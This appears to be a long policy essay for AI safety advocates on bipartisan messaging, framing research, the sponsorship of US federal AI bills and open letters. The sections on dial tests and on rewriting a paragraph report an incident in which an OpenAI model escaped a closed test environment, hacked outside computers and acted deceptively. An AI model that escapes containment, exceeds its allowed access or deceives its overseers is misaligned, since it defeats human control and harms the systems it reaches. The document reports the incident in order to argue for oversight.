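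"Guardrails" offends hardly anyone, because it doesn't specify who sets the rules or how strict they are. Republicans who want voluntary standards and Democrats who want licences can both support guardrails. The word is useful in a headline or a first meeting, but in a letter about a bill it can hide a disagreement that will come out later.

Many voters will not know the term "existential risk," which philosophers use for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. "Human extinction" is clearer but can still divide people, since Democrats are more likely than Republicans to call the risk high. A libertarian may take it as a pretext for a new federal agency, and someone on the left may take it as marketing by companies that want their products to seem all-powerful. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that extinction warnings have not led to sustained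 public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. It says concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs.

A "pause" is more popular with Democrats than with Republicans, and many conservatives immediately ask whether China would pause too. Support also depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Advocates who want a pause should say how long it would last, what would end it and which other countries it would cover. A promise to "regulate AI" will not reassure everyone about China either. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters would accept stricter rules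 even if China might take the lead, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats.

"Human control" polls best with both parties. The figures probably overstate its popularity, because the poll asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and people tend to agree with ones that sound reasonable. The phrase also doesn't specify which humans are in control. A conservative who pictures DeSantis's "way to pull the plug" may object if the bill gives that power to a federal official, and a progressive may object if control rests with a few billionaires. It helps to say who could shut an AI system down and who could order them to do it.

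### Governments that changed the name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 under a Conservative government. In February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government said the institute's work would not change, but also that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The renaming came days after the Paris meeting of a summit series that had also dropped "safety" from its name. As Whittlestone points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, it was the "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 and the "AI Action Summit" by 2025.

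In March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the agency's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its official purpose changed from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation. But the administration's AI Action Plan then directed the center to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, one of the main things safety advocates had wanted the old institute to do.

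A campaign to keep the old name would have protected only the wording, since the testing continued after the change. Advocates still need to check whether any work was dropped when the name changed. In both countries, the government kept the work on weapons and hacking but lost interest in bias. The German Marshall Fund advises European officials dealing with Washington to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead of "AI safety". American advocates could do the same, provided the term they choose accurately describes their proposal.

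In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies need not alter existing regulations or contracts. The new term covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, but the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition to him. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order in full. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord the same day.

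Trump said the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. The article also quotes a computer scientist who called the change "just marketing" and an ethicist who doubted it would stick. The new term creates a problem for safety advocates because researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a future AI that outperforms people at every task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explains. Sanders and Casar want to ban that kind of system, but a voter who has learned the president's usage could reasonably think they want to ban chatbots.

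The new term may also become a sign of party loyalty. If Republicans say "SI" and Democrats say "AI", audiences will draw conclusions about a speaker's politics from either abbreviation before they hear the argument. Advocates can mostly avoid this by using "AI", which remains the term in federal law and ordinary speech, and by not mocking people who say "SI". In place of "superintelligence" they can write "AI systems more capable than people at almost everything", which is longer but cannot be mistaken for the software on someone's phone.

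### What experiments on wording have found

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer are the best-known advocates of moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from the audience's values instead of one's own. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they found that conservatives became more supportive of protecting the environment after reading about pollution as contamination, which appeals to a concern with purity. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), conservatives became more supportive of universal health care after reading that uninsured people spread disease, and liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor Americans overcome inequality. People rarely argue this way unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked participants to write an argument to persuade the other side, only 9% of liberals and 8% of conservatives appealed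 to the other side's values.

Later tests have given mixed results. Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer reported in 2023 that conservatives and moderates were more supportive of an economically progressive candidate who talked about patriotism, family and tradition, and that the candidate did not lose liberals' support. That is encouraging for anyone who needs one message for everybody, though Willer was testing his own idea. A much larger project tested climate messages on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message that appealed to values such as purity, authority and loyalty did worse than some others on belief in climate change, support for climate policy and willingness to share information.

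*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is even less encouraging about moral reframing. In experiments in Britain, chatbots told to use moral reframing persuaded people less than chatbots simply told to be as persuasive as they could, while chatbots told to supply information did better. Chatbots may just be bad at moral reframing, but the result fits Bullock's finding that voters respond to facts about a policy when they are given them. Overall, appealing to an audience's values might help a little, but probably not enough to make up for a lack of evidence.

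No published randomised experiment seems to have tested moral reframing on frontier AI safety and reported the results by party, though several studies come close.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers the messages closest to the arguments that safety advocates use. In July and August 2026, the research firm played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script quoted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives with the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked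 others and behaved deceptively. This time, both liberals and conservatives found the danger plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Conservatives in these groups preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is a more demanding policy than many advocates would have proposed to them.

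Engagious changed more than one thing between the rounds of dial tests and did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the tests can't show why the second round went better. The reason may have been the incident, greater news coverage of AI by then, or different participants. But the advice to give a real example before asking people to imagine a catastrophe is easy to follow and would be sensible without the study.

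Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes blocking state AI laws. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed voters statements from well-known people without saying who had made them.

| Statement from | Main point | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60 |
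| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44 |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38 |
| David Sacks | Clear away red tape so American companies win | 35 |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32 |

Pope Leo's statement may have done well because it is hard to object to moral discernment. The statements also differ in length and tone, so the results show which ones people liked but not which words they liked them for. Toscano and Stone asked a more useful question about blame. They found that 70% of respondents wanted major financial penalties for the company when AI persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them when an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. Advocates can therefore get a strong reaction without talking about children if they describe the disaster concretely enough.

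They also ran an experiment that told each voter that a Democratic or a Republican candidate held a particular position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters became more favourable to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state AI laws. The experiment did not test audits, incident reports or shutdown powers, so it provides little evidence about frontier safety bills.

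Other researchers have found that what people hear about AI can change their views on regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly showed some of their 2,142 American participants a positive message about AI's effect on the environment, and the message reduced support for regulation. Advocates who begin by praising AI's benefits to sound balanced may therefore lose support for regulation. In a pilot survey of 250 people, described in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), defining AI as a process for finding patterns in data made participants less likely to think of it as conscious or sentient. That definition suits a campaign about biased data, but it could make warnings about loss of control harder to believe.

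Legislators may respond to different things from voters. Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators about AI policy, including either a story or expert information, and found that the stories got about as much attention as the expert information. An advocate meeting a legislator could reasonably bring both.

### One paragraph rewritten

Suppose an advocacy group has drafted this paragraph for a letter to a state legislature with members from both parties. Both versions are invented.

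> Existential risk from misaligned AI is the defining issue of our time. The CEOs of the leading labs admit that their technology could end humanity, yet Big Tech keeps racing ahead for profit. We call on lawmakers to pause superintelligence and pass robust regulation that makes AI safe, fair and equitable for all.

A version for a mixed audience might read:

> AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at almost everything, and nobody yet knows how to make sure people could control them. This year an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into outside computers. A failure by a much more powerful system could be far worse, and we believe it could cause human extinction. We ask you to require the companies building the most powerful AI to report serious incidents, let independent experts test their systems, and keep a reliable way to turn them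 off.

| Original wording | What replaced it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Existential risk from misaligned AI" | A plain description of the control problem, with extinction mentioned later | Readers need not know the jargon, and they meet a real event before the worst case |
| "The CEOs of the leading labs admit" | The escaped OpenAI model | Conservatives in the dial tests found the incident more convincing than the executives |
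| "Big Tech keeps racing ahead for profit" | What the companies are trying to build | Hawley's supporters might like the attack, but pro-business Republicans might not, and the request does not depend on it |
| "Pause superintelligence" | Three duties on developers | Federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" for all AI |
| "Robust regulation" | The same three duties | Conservatives preferred specific measures to regulation in general |
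| "Safe, fair and equitable for all" | Nothing | The three duties would not make AI fairer, and arguments about racial equity divided legislators in Illinois and Colorado |

Unlike the others, the fourth change alters what the group asks for. It is honest only if the group has decided to ask for less. A group that still wants a pause should ask for one, in words such as "stop training more powerful systems until independent experts agree that people can control them".

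The rewrite still mentions extinction, although leaving it out would probably be safer with some readers. The group believes the risk is real, and a legislator who learned that later would wonder why the letter had omitted it. Nobody has tested this paragraph. A group with a modest budget could show each version to a random half of a few thousand voters and compare their responses by party.

### When reframing misleads or leaves people out

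Critics of reframing can point to Feinberg and Willer's health-care message. A liberal who supports universal health care out of compassion, but tells conservatives that uninsured people spread disease, is not giving their own reason. The reason may be true, but the audience learns little about what the speaker wants or will ask for next. The equivalent in AI policy would be to promote a frontier safety bill as child protection because child protection polls well.

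Choosing which true reason to give first is normal in politics. It becomes deceptive when the audience would feel tricked on learning the rest. Advocates can check this by imagining a legislator reading the campaign's internal strategy memo. If the memo says "we emphasise hacking because people understand it, and we also worry about losing control", reading it would do little harm, so long as the public letter mentions both concerns. But the legislator would have a good reason never to trust the group again if the memo says "do not mention loss of control until the bill has passed".

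Advocates may gain less than they expect from hiding their fear of catastrophe. Participants in the first round of dial tests supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who supports incident reports because of hacking is unlikely to stop because the advocate also fears something worse. The title of one advocate's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to mention extinction risk but not open with it.

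The objection about discrimination is harder to answer. Supporters of Idaho's bill won unanimous approval partly by dropping the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. Defendants gained the right to see how it worked, but no assurance that its results would be fair. In Illinois a Democrat, Representative Flowers, warned that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. People who would have benefited from the stronger versions can fairly say that others gave up their protections to win bipartisan support.

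The compromise can be defended on two grounds, though neither shows that openness was enough. The Idaho bill had barely survived its committee, so the stronger version might not have become law. Public documents also let outside researchers look for bias themselves.

Safety advocates face this choice less directly, because an audit for dangerous capabilities and an audit for hiring discrimination can go in separate bills. An AI safety group can keep the two apart without opposing either, and can truthfully say that discrimination is a real problem and that its own bill addresses a different one. It would be wrong to tell Republicans that discrimination is a distraction, or to remove discrimination rules from someone else's bill in exchange for votes. If it did, its critics would be right that they had lost something because of the reframing.

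The word "bias" will not bring the two sides together, because they use it to mean different things. Civil rights groups usually mean that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) uses it to mean outputs distorted by "ideologies like diversity, equity, and inclusion". Avoiding the word can at least keep the two sides from wrongly thinking they agree, so an advocate who means that software rejects qualified women should say that instead.

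Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* proposes that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms should work together, starting with more AI expertise in government. This would help both camps, since no agency can enforce rules about a technology it does not understand. But Republican legislators were 31 points less supportive than Democrats of building government capacity, so advocates should not assume that uniting the two camps will make their coalition more bipartisan.

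Telling different audiences different things creates another risk, because audiences compare messages. Letters leak, newsletters stay online, and a legislator's aide can find a group's fundraising emails in a few minutes. If a group talks to conservatives about beating China and to liberals about restraining billionaires, each side will suspect that the other heard the real plan. People who dislike regulation may already think the danger from AI is an excuse for it, and inconsistent messages would seem to confirm that.

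The evidence suggests that advocates would lose little by using one message for every audience. Argyle et al. (2025) ran two experiments in which an AI system wrote political arguments, some of them customised to the reader's traits and beliefs. All the arguments changed some minds, but customised ones worked hardly any better than a single generic one. Advocates can still choose different examples for a church and a trade union, but they should describe the same danger and ask for the same law in both places.

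Even a consistent, honest message may not keep AI safety out of party politics. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* observes that "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing and "beat China" right-wing, whatever else an advocate says. It recommends giving each side its own reason to care, finding champions in both parties, and stopping safety advocates from commenting publicly on unrelated causes. Readers who see an advocate post about immigration every week will already have decided which side the advocate is on, and a carefully worded letter about AI is unlikely to change their minds.

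## Choosing bills and winning sponsors from both parties

Careful wording does little to keep a bill from looking partisan if all its sponsors belong to one party. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that drafted frontier AI legislation, advised other advocates to endorse a bill only if it has co-sponsors from both parties. A co-sponsor is a legislator who formally signs on to another legislator's bill. Co-sponsors' names are public long before any vote, so a Republican co-sponsor gives other Republicans an early reason not to see the bill as a Democratic one.

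### Green-Lowe's rule and the replies to it

Green-Lowe thinks safety advocates ignored this advice between 2022 and 2024, most damagingly when they pushed for President Biden's executive order on AI. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so nobody in the other party has to commit to it. He also thinks the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could have reported that its model looked dangerous and then released it anyway. Preventing that would have taken further laws, and Green-Lowe argues that going around legislators made those laws harder to pass. He tells advocates to press both parties to move faster, but to accept the answer when legislators refuse.

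People who replied to him preferred the order, partly because they didn't expect Congress to do anything significant soon. That made executive action attractive to anyone who thought time was short. One argued that companies required to report bad test results have a strong incentive to avoid getting them. The same person thought the order had made it more acceptable to discuss regulating model training as well as release.

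Another reply was that advocates had given technical advice to the people in power, without acting as partisans, and that Republicans turned against the ideas because Biden adopted some of them. If that is right, it supports the rule, since the ideas would have been harder to dismiss as Biden's if a few Republicans had publicly backed them.

Green-Lowe doubted that Republican opposition would last. The Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to hear Trump's position. Trump gave it in September 2026, when he called the danger a hoax. At least one powerful Republican did not simply follow him. On the same day, Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*.

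Green-Lowe's answer to people worried about delay was to write the bill and brief legislators before a crisis. Recent history gives this some support. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) notes that the Congress elected in 2020 passed large cross-party laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the 6 January attack on the Capitol. The alarm about AI in September 2026 was a smaller test, and Congress was not ready. Senators were still arguing over their text, and the House had one week left before its election recess.

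### What the research on co-sponsors shows

In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), the political scientists Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman studied both chambers of Congress from 1973 to 2016. They compared the share of each member's co-sponsors who came from the other party with a score for how far the member's bills got, from committee action to becoming law, with more weight given to important bills. Members with a larger share of co-sponsors from the other party were more successful, whether or not their own party held the majority. Members who co-sponsored the other party's bills also attracted more co-sponsors from that party. An advocate choosing a Democratic sponsor could therefore check which Republican bills that person has co-sponsored.

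Bills that nobody objects to attract co-sponsors from both parties and would pass more often anyway, so the study does not show that adding a Republican co-sponsor to a particular bill makes it more likely to pass. As a made-up example, suppose Congress has 100 easy bills, each with a 10% chance of passing, and 900 contentious ones, each with a 1% chance, regardless of who sponsors them. If 80 of the easy bills and 90 of the contentious ones have sponsors from both parties, about 5.2% of the cross-party bills will pass, more than four times the 1.2% rate for the rest.

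Skilled legislators may also be good at both attracting co-sponsors and passing bills. The researchers could adjust for factors like seniority, but nobody can assign co-sponsors to bills at random. An older study by Rick Wilson and Cheryl Young, *Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (1997), found that co-sponsorship did little for a bill's chances. The best argument for Republican co-sponsors on a federal AI bill is still that Democrats will need four Republican votes to get past the filibuster in the new Senate. Co-sponsors help if they provide some of those votes or persuade colleagues to do so.

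Voters like cross-party cooperation more in general than in their own representatives. In two survey experiments for *Electoral Incentives and Partisan Conflict in Congress* (2011), Harbridge-Yong and Neil Malhotra found that conflict between the parties lowered everyone's confidence in Congress. But only independents and people with weak party ties preferred a member with a bipartisan image, while strong partisans liked that member less. Strong partisans are the most likely to vote in primaries, so a Republican who co-sponsors a Democrat's bill may risk losing primary votes.

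In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook used an energy law to test how sponsorship affects opinion of the bill itself. People relied less on their party when they read that some members of each party supported the law. Telling them that the two parties broadly agreed did not have this effect. Perhaps people who see their own party divided have to think about the law for themselves. Advocates need enough Republican supporters for voters to notice, but the party does not have to be united.

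### The federal bills in December 2026

Most of the serious federal proposals on AI already have sponsors from both parties, and none of the frontier bills has become law.

| Measure | Leading supporters | Main content | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Government evaluation before release | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
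| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No AI companions for minors | Passed committee 22–0 in April; awaiting a Senate vote in August |
| Removal of the freeze on state AI laws | Blackburn (R), Cantwell (D) | States keep their power to regulate AI | Passed the Senate 99–1 in July 2025 |
| Senate catastrophic-risk proposal | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty to take reasonable care; government auditors | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
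| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A working means of shutdown | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Federal standards for controlling AI agents | Announced in September 2026 |

Any bill that has not become law dies when the new Congress convenes in January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and collect co-sponsors again, so advocates have an unusually good chance to influence who signs first.

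Hawley and Blumenthal lead both of the first two bills, so bipartisan sponsorship cannot explain why the GUARD Act got further. Their Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. Reason magazine objects that the department could then nationalise the technology. Under the bill's text, though, the department would only propose options to Congress, including nationalisation. A year after introducing the bill, the two senators were still writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote.

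The GUARD Act addresses harm to children that has already happened. Parents whose children had died or hurt themselves watched the committee approve it, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Northwestern University's Medill news service reported the vote as 22 to 0. Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on that committee, Judiciary, and could argue for the bill in person. Even with unanimous committee support, the bill did not get a prompt vote in the full Senate. It joined the list of bills awaiting a Senate vote on 11 May and was still there in August, according to Hinduja (2026) in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*.

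The vote to remove the freeze on state AI laws succeeded partly because a Republican had her own reason to lead it. Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She briefly agreed with Cruz, the freeze's main supporter, to shorten it to five years, then withdrew and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in trying to remove it altogether. Fewer senators began on their side than the final count of 99 to 1 suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Removing a clause also requires less agreement than writing a law.

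The FRONTIER Act began as a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, so some summaries date the bill to June. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Broadband Breakfast reports that Utah Republican Doug Fiefia was one of them.

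The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July had a narrower rule, which would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues say her new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

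In the Senate, Thune and Cruz negotiated with Klobuchar. Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that their proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test products. Negotiators also discussed letting the government block a dangerous model and letting the company challenge that decision in federal court. The same part of the proposal would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws on AI risk.

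*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce their bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disagreement over how far the bill should go, after Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's Commerce Committee, had raised concerns in public. By 29 September Cruz had told Everett and Gold that the senators still had no agreement and that he was "frustrated by that". In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, published after the election, he still hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still disagreed about what a law should contain and whether it should override state laws.

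### Assembling the sponsors

The first task is to find a lead sponsor in each party, and the two can have different concerns. Hawley said at a September hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he wants companies to pay for the damage their AI agents do, on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also rejected any antitrust exemption that would let AI companies cooperate with one another. He would therefore probably refuse to help them coordinate a slowdown, but he might sponsor a liability clause. It helps to learn what a legislator has already rejected before asking for a meeting.

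The sponsors should then settle the text before anyone publishes it. Obernolte and Trahan agreed on a text, but most of Trahan's party had not, and her colleagues' reaction forced her to renegotiate in public. Klobuchar likewise could not speak for Cantwell. Each lead sponsor therefore needs to show the draft privately to their party's senior member on the committee and to the outside groups most likely to attack it. These discussions should start with the hardest points, which for frontier bills have been the effect on state laws and the government's power to stop a model. The two sponsors could also agree in writing which clauses neither will change without the other's consent.

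Further co-sponsors can join in pairs, one from each party, a practice that congressional staff sometimes compare to Noah's ark. Pairing keeps a popular bill from ending up with 40 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican, and it gives each Democrat who wants to sign a reason to recruit a Republican colleague. But willing supporters have to wait, which can make a bill look less popular than it is. A sponsor could relax the rule once four or five Republicans have signed, because the bill would then have enough support from both parties to seem bipartisan even if the list became uneven.

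The most useful supporters are usually members of the committee that will handle the bill. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Other members can offer amendments and press the chair to set a date for the markup. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, when Cantwell is in line to replace him. A little-known Republican on that committee could do more for a frontier AI bill than a former president. In September Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton called for action on AI, and the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* quotes Clinton as saying that the technology was becoming "too dangerous" for partisanship to paralyse Washington. But the experiments on party cues suggest that some Republicans would like a bill less if she supported it.

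Advocates can't yet know exactly which members these will be. Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper wants a separate select committee on AI, but Cruz says that would make no sense, and several Democrats who will chair committees have not endorsed it. The lead sponsors can start work now and choose the next few sponsors once the committees are settled.

### How a cross-party bill can go wrong

A single Republican sponsor may be only weak evidence of wider Republican support. Hawley is a leading sponsor or co-sponsor of bills with Democrats on frontier testing, chatbots, copyright, job losses and AI agents, and he is the only co-sponsor of a Democratic bill on liability for AI products. All of these bills satisfy Green-Lowe's rule, but if Hawley is the only Republican on a bill, his support doesn't reveal much about his party's views. The GUARD Act is more encouraging because the Republicans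 Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee also signed on to it.

A bill can have many co-sponsors from both parties and still have little committed support. The Climate Solutions Caucus, founded in the House in 2016, admitted members only in pairs, one from each party, and grew to 90. In July 2018, most of its Republicans voted for a House resolution condemning a carbon tax. Joining the caucus had let them look concerned about the climate without committing them to any policy. About half of those Republicans then lost their seats or retired at the 2018 election, since many came from competitive districts. Advocates can test a co-sponsor's commitment by asking for something that takes effort, such as a letter to the committee chair or a promise to recruit one colleague. They should also have a second Republican in mind in case the first leaves Congress.

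Winning the other party's support can also mean losing the bill's main provision. The Kids Online Safety Act would make online platforms take reasonable measures to protect users under 17, and it has 75 co-sponsors in the Senate, 15 more than the 60 votes needed to defeat a filibuster. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117, without this duty of care, which senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blackburn, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the House version "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). The package won a large bipartisan majority but left out what the bill's campaigners most wanted.

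An advocacy group can protect itself by deciding what it will not give up before anyone is invested in a particular compromise, ideally before negotiations begin. For a frontier bill, that minimum might be audits by people the company does not control, a fixed deadline for reporting incidents, and freedom for states to keep stronger laws, so that a weak federal law could not override those in California and New York. If the bill falls below the minimum, the group should withdraw its endorsement, however many Republicans have signed on. Advocates will disagree about where to set the minimum. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group already thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

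Green-Lowe said that bipartisan advocacy is harmless, but waiting for a partner can use up time that advocates do not have. While the Senate talks stalled, some Democrats stopped waiting. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks on 7 October. According to Crowell & Moring, it would make developers promptly report events such as losing control of an AI agent. Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced a bill with no Republican sponsor, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

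These Democratic proposals are still useful to an advocate who follows Green-Lowe's rule. Cantwell is the probable next chair of the Commerce Committee, and her framework indicates what she would accept, so a Republican looking for a deal could start from it. Advocates can comment on the text and suggest Republican partners without formally endorsing it. The same approach would suit the FRONTIER Act if Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, and some of the other Republicans might accept her changes. Nathaniel Moran, who leads the Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu and co-chairs the new AI safety caucus, would be an obvious person to ask.

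A group might set a deadline, such as the end of April 2027, for finding a Republican lead sponsor for a strong bill, so that the search doesn't go on indefinitely. If nobody agreed, it could back a narrower bill that already had a Republican lead sponsor, or endorse the strong bill without one and accept the risk of making it look Democratic. The second option would suit a Democratic-run state better than Congress, although even in such a state a single Republican co-sponsor would make the law harder to portray as partisan.

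### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit based in London, has recruited politicians across parties in Britain by meeting them one at a time. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez wrote that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third were from the House of Commons, about a third from the unelected House of Lords, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI then asked each of them to support the same public position, that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It told all of them that it was worried about human extinction.

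By December 2025 more than 100 had agreed. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and two Conservatives, Zac Goldsmith and the former AI minister Jonathan Berry. A politician from either party who was asked to sign could see names from the other party on the list. The campaign is good evidence that a group can talk plainly about extinction and still attract politicians from rival parties. It does not show how many would have refused a more detailed request, because the position did not specify what the regulation would contain.

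Agreeing was also easier in Britain than it would be in Congress. Members of the Lords never face voters, and British parties do not choose their candidates in American-style primaries. But backbenchers, members who hold no government post, have less power over legislation than members of Congress, because the government controls most of Parliament's time and can usually rely on its majority. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes got a bill to create an AI regulator through the Lords in 2024, but it died when the prime minister called an election. Labour's manifesto that year promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the new government had not published a bill by the end of 2025. British advocates therefore need to persuade a few ministers as well as a long list of backbenchers. They can use the list to show those ministers that the opposition would be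 unlikely to attack them for acting.

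## Deciding which open letters and public statements to sign

Anyone who signs an open letter publicly endorses its text and shows a willingness to appear beside the other signers. The politicians who joined ControlAI's list in Britain, for example, endorsed a sentence about regulation and agreed to be listed with their rivals. Far more people see a headline about a letter than read the letter, so the names often leave a stronger impression than the text.

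In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement against building superintelligence, and news outlets highlighted different signers. Gizmodo's headline was *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. CNA's headline, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, referred to Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck before the scientists. A little-known economist who signed because of the text could not control which signers the public would associate with it.

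Letters are still useful because they show people that others share their view. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees wrote in support of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models to spy on Americans or run autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the employees argued that the Pentagon's strategy worked only while nobody knew where the others stood.

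### Four AI letters compared

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over AI, so signers endorsed several complaints and a drastic remedy.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, asked people to sign a 22-word sentence. The *Statement on AI Risk* calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy proposals, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and continue building AI.

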